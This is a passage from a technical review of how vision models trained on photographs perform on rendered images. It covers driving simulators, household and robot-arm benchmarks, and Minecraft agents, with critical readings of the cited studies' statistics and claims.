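On the original route, the same detector lost 2% of its accuracy with UniSim and 45% with Instant-NGP. Knowing only that a scene is rendered is therefore not enough to predict a model's accuracy, which fits robot builders' reports of detectors that fail in one simulator and work in another. BEVFormer's 24% drop on NeuRAD's images falls between these figures, but the datasets differ. The sensors used for nuScenes have lower resolution than those of other large driving datasets, which makes its scenes harder to reconstruct.

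The loss with UniSim was small, but the car's planned route still changed. When Yang and colleagues fed the detections to a motion planner, the planned positions five seconds ahead differed between real and simulated images by an average of 6.09, presumably in metres, and by 13.44 with Instant-NGP. *RealEngine* (2025), by contrast, reports a gap of only about 1% in overall driving scores between real scenarios and simulated copies, for models trained only on real data. A score can stay the same while the route changes, if both routes are acceptable. The *RealEngine* test also did not let the planner's choices affect what it saw next, so small errors could not build up. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) did have a vehicle drive on simulated input. It found that pure simulation produced large perception gaps, especially for the camera, and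 that these contributed to driving failures. Mixing real and simulated elements narrowed the gaps.

In two studies, detectors transferred better in one direction between photographs and renders than in the other, and the theoretical bound could not have predicted either asymmetry. In the UniSim results with Instant-NGP, a detector trained on renders scored 34.0 on photographs, while one trained on photographs scored 22.6 on renders. In Chen and Negrut's rock test, the detector trained on photographs transferred better. Its difference between photographs and general-purpose renders was 0.23, compared with 0.38 for the detector trained on those renders.

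Conventional simulators are closer to games because they draw modelled objects instead of reconstructing photographs. *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis* (2016) introduced Virtual KITTI, a set of game-engine copies of KITTI videos. In its tests, models that track objects through a video performed similarly on the real and virtual versions, but changing the camera angle, lighting or weather in the virtual version reduced their accuracy.

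A more recent test found a much larger gap. In *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real*, Lim, Jeon and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Korean driving recordings in MORAI SIM, a simulator with models of the actual districts, and replaced each recorded vehicle with the most similar one in the simulator's library. Detectors trained on the real images kept 47.5% (FCOS3D), 51.4% (PETR) and 57.6% (DETR3D) of their mAP on the renders. The gap may be larger than in Virtual KITTI because these detectors must estimate a car's distance in metres, which is not needed to follow its outline through a video.

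These pairs are also imperfect, because the corners of the simulated vehicles were 0.57 m from the real ones on average. Lim and colleagues scored the detections against the real positions, so even a perfect detector would have lost some of its score. They warn that misplacement and appearance both contribute to the loss. When they converted the renders into photo-like images, the detectors still kept just 59% to 69% of their mAP, so appearance probably explains much less than the whole loss.

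### Image similarity as a warning sign

If a quickly computed image metric could predict these losses, developers would not have to test every model on every renderer. Lindström and colleagues compared four metrics with BEVFormer's detection agreement, one driving sequence at a time. All four correlated with agreement, LPIPS and FID most strongly. LPIPS compares a pretrained network's responses to a photograph and its matching render, while FID, a Fréchet distance like the one OriginLab used, compares whole sets of images. PSNR and SSIM compare pixels and local structure more directly and had more outliers.

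This relationship may hold only for one type of renderer. NeuRAD's images had an LPIPS of about 0.26, where lower means more similar, while Lim and colleagues' simulator images had 0.68. Yet PETR lost 48% of its mAP on NeuRAD's images and 49% on the simulator's, and FCOS3D lost slightly less on the simulator's images than on NeuRAD's. A game frame that looks less like a photograph may therefore not cause a larger loss, although the two studies used different data and misplaced vehicles would have worsened the simulator's LPIPS. LPIPS also cannot be calculated for most game frames, because it needs a matching photograph. FID does not need one, but without matching scenes it would reflect differences in content as well as appearance.

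Neither metric accounts for how familiar a viewpoint is. When Lindström and colleagues rotated the rendered cameras by 15°, MapTRv2's mAP fell from 56.0 to 35.3, although the images did not look noticeably worse. Adding rotated renders to the training data raised it to 51.5. Much of the loss therefore seems to have come from the camera angle, which was rare in the original training data.

### Changing the realism of a household simulator

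*ENACT* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) varied realism without changing the tasks. It tests vision-language models using BEHAVIOR, a simulator in which robots do household chores. In the forward task, the model receives a starting image and a list of actions, and has to put shuffled images of the results in order. In the inverse task, it receives the images in order and has to put the shuffled actions in order.

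The researchers prepared the same frames at four levels of realism. The baseline used ray tracing, which computes lighting by following rays through the scene. A less realistic version omitted reflections, ambient light and other effects, and a more realistic one used path tracing, a slower method that simulates light more fully. For the most realistic version, the image generator GPT-image-1 repainted the frames as photographs, instructed to keep every object's shape and position. These frames are only a substitute for real photographs, and Wang and colleagues note that such generators often make mistakes with robot grippers.

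They tested two models from 2025, GPT-5 mini and InternVL3.5-241B, on 300 questions, half for each task. Neither model's accuracy changed significantly at any level of realism (all p ≥ 0.2). InternVL3.5-241B also scored about the same on 960 questions from real videos as in the simulator, though the videos showed different scenes.

The test could have missed a modest effect. If scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of about 0.35, a difference between two groups of 150 has to reach roughly 8 percentage points to be significant. The study also used a test for unrelated groups, even though each version contained the same questions, and a paired test would probably have detected smaller differences. The test did detect some camera effects, however, and the camera mattered more than the rendering for GPT-5 mini. Much wider fields of view significantly reduced the model's accuracy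 on both tasks, and raising the camera by half a metre lowered it by 13 points on the forward task.

Ordering events also requires little judgment of distance. A model must notice that the fridge is now open or that the gripper is holding a drill, but the answer is the same whether it judges the fridge to be 2 m or 3 m away. Reasoning errors may also hide vision errors, since GPT-5 mini got fewer than half of the steps right in the longest forward sequences, compared with about 95% for people. Having robot policies grasp objects under altered simulator textures is a stricter test.

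The driving tests do require positions in metres, but with a tolerance suited to cars. If a detector placed the Minecraft block from the earlier example at 5.9 m instead of 4 m, the error would be within the 2 m limit for detection agreement, but the agent would wrongly treat the block as out of reach.

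## Builders' reports: agents that rely on vision in rendered worlds

An agent that digs in Minecraft or picks up a mug has less room for error than a car detector. Builders of such agents describe in their papers where a vision model failed in a game or simulator and what they used instead. These papers are case reports, since a builder often changes the model, the prompt and the environment together, keeps what works, and has little reason to find out which change helped.

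### From a wrong distance to a failed action

The harm a distance error does depends on how the agent uses the estimate. Suppose a Minecraft agent wants to stop 3 m from a tree that is 10 m away, and its depth model makes every distance 1.5 times too long. If the agent plans the whole walk from one frame, it estimates 15 m, tries to walk 12 m and runs into the trunk. If it makes a new estimate after every step, it stops when the estimate reaches 3 m, which puts it 2 m from the tree and still able to chop. A model that halves every distance is worse for this task, because the agent stops 6 m away and swings without reaching the tree. Zhao and colleagues reported an error in this direction, in which GPT-4o attacked a tree too early.

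*VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm agent whose controller runs 15 times a second, while the vision-language model that supervises it checks the scene once every five seconds. Each call to a cloud-hosted model takes about one to five seconds, so the arm may finish a bad grasp before the supervisor reacts.

Some errors don't lower an agent's success rate. *MetaSpace* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives three examples. One agent takes three steps instead of two, but the task still counts as done because the virtual environment has no physical collisions. Another misjudges a direction and corrects itself by trial and error, which wastes steps. A third mistakes a 2 m door for a 1.8 m one but still gets through because the agent is only 1.7 m tall.

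Xu and colleagues find such errors by checking an agent's answers against each other instead of against the truth. For instance, the distance from the sofa to the lamp should equal the distance from the lamp to the sofa. If a chair looks twice as tall in a second frame, the agent should say it is about half as far away. Six agents built on multimodal language models averaged between 0.44 and 0.52, where 1 means no contradictions, and people scored 0.96. The agents were weakest on directions, scoring below 0.38, and mostly scored above 0.5 on distances and sizes.

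These scores do not measure the domain gap, because the images came from simulated homes, a simulated robot arm and a simulated drone, with no photographs for comparison. The rules also cannot detect a uniform error in scale. If every distance is 1.5 times too long, all the ratios and sums still agree, so the agent that walked into the tree could get a perfect score on distance.

An agent can also be wrong about whether it has finished. Chen and colleagues compared the supervising model's verdicts with the simulator's true state over 90 episodes per model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly reported a subtask as complete 22 times, and GPT-5.5 did so 66 times. They missed a completed subtask 35 and 23 times, respectively, which wastes steps because the agent keeps working on something it has already done. These errors occurred on highly realistic renders, where the builders report that their vision tools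 worked. Supervision still helped overall, with the agent recovering from its failures in 38 of the 70 episodes that had any, compared with 11 of 86 for the robot controller alone.

### VistaWise and its untested claim about depth models

Fu, Ren and colleagues (2025) make the most explicit complaint about depth models in a game, in *VistaWise*. Their agent plays the ordinary desktop version of Minecraft with mouse and keyboard. An object detector finds trees, ores and inventory items on the screen. GPT-4o receives their names and positions as text and chooses the next action.

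Fu and colleagues considered distance a significant challenge because, they say, the gap between real and virtual images "renders deep estimation models trained on real-world data ineffective" ("deep" is presumably a slip for "depth"). But they name no depth model and report no test of one. Their experiments compare agents, language models and ways of retrieving knowledge, and the six appendices cover the icons, training frames, world settings, and the agent's skills, knowledge graph and prompt.

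The missing details matter because the fix depends on the type of failure. Rescaling would correct a wrong focal length but not a wrong depth order.

Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) make a similar remark about Minecraft in *LoopNav*. They recorded more than 200 hours of walks through the game to test whether video-generating models remember places they have already shown. The recordings contain no depth data. They write that Depth Anything could supply depth maps, but that a gap remains between these and true 3D data. They don't measure the gap, and there would be some gap even on photographs, since no depth estimator is perfect. They suggest scanning the world through the Minecraft server instead, but expect this to need a lot of computation.

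Both remarks are plausible, given the large errors that Zhou and colleagues measured on other games. But neither paper provides its own evidence that depth models fail in Minecraft, so a builder who cites them for that claim is citing an opinion.

### A detector and two pixel thresholds

Fu and colleagues used each object's size on the screen instead of a depth model. They fine-tuned YOLOv10-L, a pretrained object detector, on 471 frames of gameplay video in which they had labelled 3,304 objects. Only seven of the 23 classes are objects in the game world, such as trunks, iron ore and lava. The other 16 are inventory icons, which account for about 69% of the labels.

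The detector draws a box around each object, and the agent compares the box's width with a threshold of 110 pixels and its height with a threshold of 275 pixels. Fu and colleagues chose both thresholds empirically. GPT-4o receives the result as a phrase in its prompt stating that the target's distance is greater than, close to or less than the interaction range. The agent's instructions for mining logs and ores give that range as 5 m, slightly more than the game's default reach of 4.5 m.

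The distance that corresponds to a pixel threshold depends on the object's size, the height of the game window and the field of view. By the pinhole formula, an object of size H shrinks to k pixels at a distance of f·H/k, where the focal length f depends on the window height and field of view. Fu and colleagues report a 1080p monitor but not the window size or the field of view, so the table gives four possibilities.

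| Window height, vertical field of view | 1 m wide trunk is 110 pixels wide at | 1 m tall ore block is 275 pixels tall at |
|---|---|---|
| 1,080 pixels, 70° | 7.0 m | 2.8 m |
| 720 pixels, 70° | 4.7 m | 1.9 m |
| 1,080 pixels, 90° | 4.9 m | 2.0 m |
| 720 pixels, 90° | 3.3 m | 1.3 m |

With a 720-pixel window and the default field of view, the width threshold is met at a distance close to the player's actual reach. If the game were switched to full screen, the same threshold would make the agent start chopping from 7 m away.

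The distances these thresholds represent depend on the object as well as the window. Since 275 is two and a half times 110, the pair suits a trunk with about two and a half blocks showing. An ore block is as tall as it is wide, so for ore the two thresholds represent very different distances, and the paper does not explain how the agent combines them. A trunk seen corner-on is up to 1.41 m across, which would raise the 4.7 m in the table to 6.6 m. If the detector drew one box around two adjacent ore blocks, the width threshold would be met at twice the intended distance.

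Such a coarse rule can still be good enough because the agent only needs to choose between walking and digging, and if it digs too early, it can move closer on the next turn. Mistakes were also less dangerous in the test worlds because Fu and colleagues had turned off lava lakes, where a misjudged step can be fatal. Since they chose the thresholds for the game itself, the rule does not depend on how cameras work or how surfaces look in photographs, but someone has to set it again whenever the display changes.

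The fine-tuning is weak evidence that photograph-trained detectors fail because of how Minecraft looks. YOLOv10's standard weights were trained on photographs labelled with 80 classes, which include people, cars and chairs but not ore, lava or tree trunks. The detector would have needed new training to find those things even if Minecraft had looked exactly like a photograph.

### Fifteen runs and a comparison of three

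VistaWise's main test was to obtain a diamond, which requires a long chain of steps from wood to an iron pickaxe. It succeeded in five of 15 runs (33%). ROCKET-1, the best of the seven earlier agents compared, succeeded 25% of the time. With so few runs, the 95% confidence interval for VistaWise extends from about 15% to 58%, so its lead could be due to chance. Fu and colleagues also took the other agents' results from earlier papers instead of running those agents in the same worlds.

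To see whether the detector helped, they compared it with the built-in vision of three general-purpose models, running each combination three times. The table shows how many of the three runs reached each of three milestones: the first goal, a wooden pickaxe and the last goal.

| Model | Own vision | Detector only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2, 0, 0 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
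| Qwen-VL-Max | 0, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 | 3, 0, 0 |

Across GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all six runs with the detector produced a wooden pickaxe, while none of the six that relied on the models' own vision did. That difference is too large to be luck, even with so few runs. Fu and colleagues conclude that general vision is inadequate for complex tasks and that a detector improves the agent's spatial perception.

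But distance may have little to do with it. To craft a wooden pickaxe, the agent has to supply the screen coordinates of the planks and sticks in its inventory, and a detector trained mostly on icons provides those coordinates. Without the detector, GPT-4o reached the first goal every time and then got stuck at a step that consists largely of clicking on small pictures. A model that judged distances perfectly but clicked 30 pixels too far to the left could have failed at the same step. No run used a depth estimator, so the comparison does not test the claim about depth models either. The three models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

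VistaWise's own failures do not look like distance errors. It made an iron pickaxe in 11 of the 15 runs, which required approaching and mining trees, stone and iron ore many times. Six of those 11 runs then failed before it obtained a diamond, the rarest mineral in its world.

### Object detectors that failed in one simulator and worked in another

*VoLo* reports a more specific failure, in recognition rather than distance. Its robot agent can call several vision tools trained almost entirely on real images. GroundingDINO draws boxes around objects that match a text description, SAM2 and SAM3 trace an object's outline, and Molmo2 points to a named object. The agent then grasps whatever the tools mark.

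Chen and colleagues first tried established benchmarks that use MuJoCo, a physics simulator with a simple built-in renderer. In an appendix, they list three ways in which the tools failed:

- GroundingDINO frequently found nothing, or put the wrong label on everyday objects such as mugs, plates and baskets.
- SAM2 and SAM3 either returned no outline or outlined the wrong object.
- Molmo2 pointed at the centre of the image in scenes with flat shading, regardless of where the object was.

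Errors like these lead directly to bad actions. If Molmo2 points to the middle of the picture when the robot needs to put something down, the agent looks up the depth at that pixel and moves the gripper there, even if the bowl is at the edge of the table. The action can fail even when the depth is accurate.

Chen and colleagues say the same tools worked in Isaac Sim because its path-traced images look realistic enough. They saw the three failures in LIBERO, RoboCerebra and VLABench, which all use MuJoCo, so they blame the renderer rather than the objects in any one benchmark.

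That inference is reasonable but incomplete. Three benchmarks with the same renderer may also have similar objects, with simple shapes and plain textures. The path-traced scenes had different objects, including 247 household items from an NVIDIA collection, and a different camera set-up. Image size may differ too, since robot-learning benchmarks often use small camera images, and a mug that covers a few dozen pixels is hard to recognise even in a photograph. Chen and colleagues did not tune the tools for RoboCerebra or VLABench, and a lower confidence threshold might have recovered some of the boxes GroundingDINO missed. To isolate the renderer's effect, they would have had to render the same scene both ways, with the same objects and camera. They also give no failure rates, so "frequently" could mean a third of the images or nearly all of them.

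The evidence that the tools work on path-traced images is mostly indirect. The full agent completed 41.8% of the tasks with these images, and 38.5% when GroundingDINO and SAM2 replaced SAM3, a difference that could be due to chance. A version without any of these tools, which only gave a learned robot controller instructions in words, still completed 35.0%. The full agent could therefore do well even if the tools were not very accurate.

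Another version dropped the learned controller and relied on the vision tools for every grasp. It succeeded in 17.8% of simulated trials and 45.2% of real-robot trials, but the two figures are not directly comparable because the real trials covered only 14 of the 126 tasks. Some of the difference could reflect a domain gap that path tracing had not closed, though Chen and colleagues suspect the simulated contact physics instead.

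Poor recognition was one reason they abandoned the MuJoCo benchmarks. Another was that the robot controller, which was trained for LIBERO, apparently made almost no use of language. They gave it ten multi-step tasks with 24 conditions to satisfy, and it satisfied 35% of the conditions with full instructions and 30% with no instructions. It had apparently learned what to do in each familiar scene, so better object detection could not have steered it.

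Other builders have used similar tools on images that are far from photorealistic. Lian and colleagues used SAM 3.1 to outline houses, trees, flowers, grass, water, sky, sand and dirt in Minecraft frames, then used the outlines to score how well generated videos matched the original recordings. The score dropped as intended when an object disappeared from a frame, so SAM 3.1 does not fail on every simple render.

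This is not strong evidence that the outlines were right. The score compares two frames that SAM 3.1 processed in the same way, so if it mistakes a haystack for a house in both, the error doesn't affect the score. In the test with missing objects, Lian and colleagues also used the model's own outlines to decide what to remove, so the test left out any objects the model had failed to detect. Still, Minecraft's trees and houses are large and strongly textured, whereas the objects GroundingDINO missed were small tableware. A builder would learn more about whether a detector will work in a particular game by trying it on a hundred frames than by reading either report.

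### The agents that beat Minecraft read text

In October 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that a team of AI agents had finished Minecraft by defeating the Ender Dragon, the game's final opponent. The agents played without seeing the game, so their success does not show that general-purpose models have overcome their trouble seeing in rendered worlds.

*A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) is the primary account. Each of the four agents wrote short programs for Mineflayer, a software library that controls a Minecraft character, and read the text that came back. A program might make the character walk to certain coordinates and mine every iron ore within 16 blocks. Mineflayer supplies the exact type and position of each surrounding block, including blocks behind solid rock, and a plug-in plans the route. So the agents never had to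 estimate from an image how far away a block was.

Exact coordinates helped one agent estimate where the portal to the dragon was. Players look for this portal by throwing an item called an Eye of Ender, which flies towards it. The agent threw two eyes from different places, read their coordinates every 50 milliseconds and calculated where the two flight paths would cross. That point was 43 m from the portal room and about 1.3 km from the team's village. An agent working from frames would first have had to estimate each direction from a small object moving across the screen.

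Faldor and colleagues acknowledge this limit, writing that playing from pixels with a keyboard and mouse "remains much harder". They also mention two other dragon kills from 2026. In one, a Claude Opus 5 agent called 37 high-level Minecraft tools. In the other, a planner worked with a second model that selected actions, in a fixed world on Peaceful difficulty.

Even with exact information, the Gemini agents needed more than 27 hours and died 605 times, mostly because of monsters. False successes also occurred, as when one agent's program announced an achievement that had not happened. The agent withdrew the message two minutes later. These agents did not use images, so vision errors cannot explain their failures, and similar failures in an agent that does use images are not necessarily vision errors.

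### Search fails even with perfect recognition

*EviCraft* (Yi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much Minecraft agents gain from information they could not have seen. In many systems, a language model gives a command such as "mine diamond ore", and a tool looks up a diamond in the game's data, even if it is buried. The paper lists three systems, MP5, ADAM and MineLand, that also give the model screenshots but whose tools still pick targets from the game's data. An agent that receives images and finds diamonds may therefore not have found them by looking.

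Their benchmark runs the same agent in the same worlds under two rules. Under the strict rule, the agent and its tools have data only on blocks that the agent has touched or that have recently been in its line of sight. Under the loose rule, they have data on every block the game has loaded nearby. Each model played 50 runs under each rule. Three mid-sized models reached a diamond in 32% to 40% of runs under the strict rule and 76% to 94% under the loose one. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the study, reached a diamond in 72% of runs under the strict rule. It got obsidian, a later milestone, in only 12% of runs under the strict rule, compared with 82% under the loose one.

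The tools account for most of the advantage. When two of the mid-sized models received only visible information but kept tools that could look up buried blocks, they recovered 70% and 98% of the score difference between the two rules.

The strict rule is more relevant to the domain gap because it lets the agent see better than any real vision model. The agent sees in all directions and in the dark, up to 64 blocks away, and it knows the exact type and position of every block in view, so it makes no recognition or distance errors. Yet with any of the three mid-sized models, it still fails to find a diamond in most runs.

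Yi and colleagues traced the failures by running each stage of the game separately with DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, one of the mid-sized models, and found that it had trouble deciding where to dig. When everything it needed was visible or already in its inventory, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts under the strict rule and 149 under the loose one. When it had to find something hidden, it succeeded in 41 under the strict rule and 125 under the loose one. People with the same restricted information completed the diamond stage in 22 of 30 attempts, compared with 11 for the model, so the task was feasible.

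VistaWise's results show a similar drop. Its success rate fell from 73% at the iron pickaxe to 33% at the diamond, while the mid-sized models under the strict rule fell from 82–92% to 32–40%. The two studies used different game versions, models and limits, so the match could be a coincidence. But agents with perfect perception also lose many runs at this point, so VistaWise's losses there don't have to come from its detector or its pixel thresholds.

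The limited field of view of an ordinary camera also hurts performance. When Yi and colleagues narrowed the strict rule to a 110° cone in front of the agent, DeepSeek v4.1 Flash's diamond rate fell from 32% to 10%. More realistic graphics would not prevent this drop, because the missing information is outside the agent's view.

How much the domain gap still matters therefore depends on what an agent has access to. If a game exposes its data, a builder can avoid the gap completely, as Faldor and colleagues did. Many games don't, which is why Fu and colleagues made VistaWise work from the screen. Some agents that play from the screen learned from game footage or their own play, so they need features learned from photographs far less. Video PreTraining, for instance, learned from online gameplay videos and obtained a diamond in 15% of runs, according to figures Fu and colleagues collected. The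 gap matters more when builders assemble an agent from photograph-trained parts, as Chen and colleagues did.

*EviCraft* could measure how much imperfect vision hurts the performance of an agent of that kind. Its agents can already request first-person frames, and Yi and colleagues note that taking block types from a detector run on those frames would add recognition errors only under the strict rule. They left that experiment for later work, so nobody yet knows how many fewer diamonds the agents would get because of those errors.

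## Controlled agent experiments: changing the vision and keeping the task

To measure how much poor vision hurts an agent's performance, a researcher has to change only the images or the network that processes them. VistaWise's ablation nearly did this, but its detector also supplied the screen coordinates of inventory icons. Researchers have run larger experiments on agents that play games from frames and on robot arms in simulators.

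### Twenty-two encoders in three games

Schäfer, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Encoders for Data-Efficient Imitation Learning in Modern Video Games*, trained agents that receive only the game's frames. Each agent's encoder turns a frame into a vector. Its policy, a smaller network with some memory of earlier frames, turns the vectors into mouse movements and button presses. The policy learned to imitate the actions of people in recorded play.

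Within each game, the agents differed only in their encoders. Six encoder designs started from random weights and were trained together with the policy, using only images from the game. Schäfer and colleagues trained each design with and without augmentation, which makes small random changes to the colours, brightness and position of each frame. The other ten encoders had already been trained on large collections of real-world images and stayed frozen. They were versions of CLIP, DINOv2, FocalNet (which was trained to label photographs) and the encoder from the image generator Stable Diffusion.

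The *Minecraft* agents learned from 40 minutes of human play, then had one minute to chop a log from a tree in a new world. In *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive*, a shooting game, the agent learned from 45 minutes of play by one expert, then stood still in a practice arena and shot enemies as they approached. In *Minecraft Dungeons*, which shows the character from above at an angle, the agents learned from eight hours of recordings to fight through a level. The table gives average results for ten of the 22 configurations in the first two games.

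| Encoder | Minecraft success | Counter-Strike kills per minute |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 ViT-L/14, frozen | 32.0% | 5.5 |
| DINOv2 ViT-B/14, frozen | 25.3% | 3.0 |
| Stable Diffusion, frozen | 20.0% | 0.9 |
| CLIP ResNet50, frozen | 19.3% | 5.6 |
| FocalNet Large, frozen | 16.0% | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, frozen | 11.3% | 6.0 |
| ViT 256, trained on the game | 24.3% | 0.2 |
| ViT 256, trained on the game with augmentation | 13.7% | 5.4 |
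| ResNet 128, trained on the game | 12.7% | 0.4 |
| ResNet 128, trained on the game with augmentation | 10.0% | 17.4 |

In Minecraft, the largest DINOv2 encoder beat every encoder trained on the game, although it was trained on real-world images and never adapted to the game's blocky graphics. A smaller DINOv2 encoder also came first in *Minecraft Dungeons*. In Counter-Strike, the agent with the best frozen encoder made 6.0 kills per minute, about a third of the 17.4 made with the best game-trained encoder. On the same task, a person who does not play games made 14.3 and a strong player 33.2.

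Performance also varied greatly among the frozen encoders. In Minecraft, agents using the largest DINOv2 succeeded almost three times as often as those using CLIP ViT-B/16. The fact that an encoder was trained on photographs is therefore not enough to predict how useful it will be in a game.

### How firm the Minecraft result is

Schäfer and colleagues trained each agent three times from different random starting points and tested each Minecraft agent in 100 worlds. They report that the largest DINOv2 significantly outperformed all but the noisiest of the other encoders. Their significance test relies on the spread between the three runs, which was suspiciously small. At a success rate of about 30% over 100 worlds, chance alone can produce a standard error of up to 4.6 percentage points, but the three DINOv2 runs had a standard deviation of only 1.6. If all the runs are pooled, DINOv2's lead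 of 7.7 points over the best game-trained encoder is about twice its standard error. The lead is probably real but could be much smaller than 7.7 points, especially since both encoders are the best of about a dozen.

The result also depended on the amount of data. With a tenth of the recordings, about three and a half minutes of play, the two largest DINOv2 encoders scored 15% and 17%, while two game-trained encoders scored 10% and 16.5%. Schäfer and colleagues had expected performance to drop less with the frozen encoders, since these needed no further training. They suggest that with so little data the policy, rather than the encoder, limits the agent.

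For comparison, they ran five versions of Video PreTraining (VPT), the model that learned Minecraft from online gameplay videos. These had trained on orders of magnitude more game data. The two smallest succeeded in 54% and 55% of runs, well above any agent in the main experiment, but the largest succeeded in only 25%, below DINOv2. VPT also has a different policy network, so its lead does not show how much photographic features reduce success. It does suggest that agents can do much better than 32% on this task.

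### Why the more realistic game went worse

The frozen encoders compared less well with the game-trained ones in Counter-Strike than in the less realistic games, even though Counter-Strike's arena has ordinary walls and human figures. This suggests that the domain gap does not depend simply on how realistic a game looks.

Schäfer and colleagues suggest that low contrast may explain this. The enemies stand out little from the mostly grey arena, so a frozen encoder may produce nearly the same vector whether or not an enemy is present. An encoder trained on the game can learn to detect this faint difference, because doing so improves the imitation. Heatmaps of the image regions that influenced the agents' actions offer some support. Many encoders responded to areas around enemies, but this pattern was less clear for most of the frozen ones. The study did not test the explanation directly by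 recolouring the enemies or the walls.

Augmentation may account for much of the difference too. It raised ResNet 128 from 0.4 to 17.4 kills per minute in Counter-Strike and improved the average of all six designs. Without it, only one game-trained encoder had a higher average than the best frozen one, 6.8 against 6.0, and the game-trained encoder's results varied widely between runs. The frozen encoders were used without augmentation because Schäfer and colleagues computed the vector for each recorded frame once, before training the policy. This cut the training time for the largest DINOv2 agent by 98%, but the policy trained on only one version of each frame. A fairer comparison would compute vectors for several altered copies of every frame.

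The tasks also differ in how precisely the player must aim. A tree trunk can fill much of the frame, so it is easy to hit, whereas in a shooter the player has to place the crosshair on a small, moving figure. CLIP learned to match whole pictures with captions, which rarely depends on exactly where anything is. But the loss of position information can't be the full explanation, because the Stable Diffusion encoder learned to reconstruct pictures, which does depend on position, and it had the lowest score of all the frozen encoders in Counter-Strike.

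The games differ in too many ways for the experiment to show whether realism hurts. But it does show that realism is not a reliable guide for choosing between a frozen encoder and one trained on the game.

### Reusing features and reusing outputs

DINOv2's success in Minecraft may be compatible with Fu and colleagues' remark that depth models trained on real images are ineffective there, because a frozen encoder and a depth estimator play different roles in an agent.

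In the earlier example, a depth estimator placed a block at 6 m instead of 4 m, so an agent with a fixed 4.5 m limit wrongly treated it as out of reach. Suppose instead that a policy receives the same faulty estimates but learns from recordings of people playing. People dig when blocks are truly within 4.5 m, which corresponds to estimates below 6.75 m. The policy therefore learns to dig when the estimate is below 6.75 m, and it acts correctly even though the estimates are still wrong.

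A frozen encoder benefits in the same way. The agent's action is h(g(x)), where x is the frame, g is the frozen encoder and h is the policy. Training on the game fits h to whatever vectors g produces there. The vector for an oak made of cubes only has to differ from the vectors for frames that call for a different action, and need not resemble the vector for a real oak. With an off-the-shelf depth estimator and a fixed rule, nothing adapts to the game, so the depth estimates themselves have to be right.

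A policy cannot recover information that the encoder has discarded. If the encoder produces the same vectors with and without an enemy in view, no choice of h will make the agent shoot at the right time. The low-contrast explanation proposes that this happens in Counter-Strike. Inconsistent errors also make the policy harder to learn. If an estimator places blocks 1.5 times too far away on grass but at the correct distance on snow, a single distance threshold will be wrong on one of them, so the policy also has to learn to recognise the ground, which takes more recorded play.

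So DINOv2's 32% is not evidence that a depth estimator would be accurate in Minecraft. Although Depth Anything V2 starts from a DINOv2 encoder, the same features could support a competent tree-chopping agent and still produce a poor depth map. None of the studies described here ran the simple experiment that would settle this, which is to give the same depth estimator to two Minecraft agents, one with a fixed distance rule and one with a policy trained on the estimator's output.

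### Robot policies in a simulator

In some robotics experiments, researchers train a policy on recordings from real robots, then test it in a simulator without adapting it to the rendered images, because real tests are slow and expensive. The policy directly controls the simulated arm, so any effect of how the rendered images look shows up in its success rate.

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of such simulations called SIMPLER. They first adjusted the simulated joints until the arm followed recorded commands as the real one had. Then they reduced the difference in appearance with a procedure they call visual matching:

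1. They take a frame from a real test, erase the robot and the movable objects with an image editor, and use the result as the background behind the simulated arm and objects.
2. They cut each important object out of a real photograph, line up the simulated object with it, and copy the photographed surface onto the 3D model.
3. They recolour the simulated arm to match real video. Because the real arm's colour appears to change as it moves, they make several versions and average the results.

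As an alternative to matching the rendered scene, they averaged the results over many random backgrounds, lights and table textures. The next table compares the results of both approaches with those from a real robot. Each cell gives two success rates, the first for picking up a drink can and the second for opening and closing drawers. RT-1, RT-1-X, RT-2-X and Octo-Base are policies trained on real robot data.

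| Policy | Real robot | Random appearance | Matched appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 | 85%, 87% | 90%, 32% | 86%, 73% |
| RT-1, after 15% of its training | 92%, 80% | 81%, 27% | 71%, 57% |
| RT-1-X | 76%, 63% | 49%, 29% | 57%, 60% |
| RT-2-X | 91%, 48% | 82%, 35% | 79%, 25% |
| Octo-Base | 29%, 33% | 1%, 1% | 17%, 23% |

Appearance had a large effect on some policies and almost none on others. With random appearances, Octo-Base nearly always failed at both tasks, while RT-1 still picked up the can but succeeded at the drawer task less than half as often as on the real robot. Matching brought most of the drawer results closer to those on the real robot. RT-2-X was an exception and scored lower after matching than before.

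A separate test on drawers shows the effect more clearly because it kept the physics and the camera the same. Three of the policies opened 22, 19 and 14 of 27 drawers on the real robot. They opened 15, 9 and 2 in the unmatched simulator, and 19, 15 and 9 after full matching. Across opening and closing, full matching reduced the average difference from reality from 27 percentage points to 14. Partial matching was less reliable. A real background alone reduced the difference to 20 points, but matching the arm and the drawers without a real background increased it to 33. Li and colleagues suspect that a scene whose parts look inconsistent can disturb a policy.

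### Success and ranking

A developer choosing between two policies may not mind if the simulator lowers both success rates, provided that the better policy still wins. Li and colleagues therefore introduced a measure of ranking errors, the mean maximum rank violation. For each policy i, it takes the largest real-world difference between that policy and any policy j that the simulator puts on the wrong side of it, then averages over all N policies:

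MMRV = (1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|,

where R is the real success rate and a correctly ordered pair counts as zero. Suppose that three policies succeed 90%, 80% and 30% of the time on a real robot. If the simulator swaps the first two, the violations are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, for an average of 0.07. If it swaps the last two, they are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.33. The measure forgives confusion between similar policies and penalises serious mistakes.

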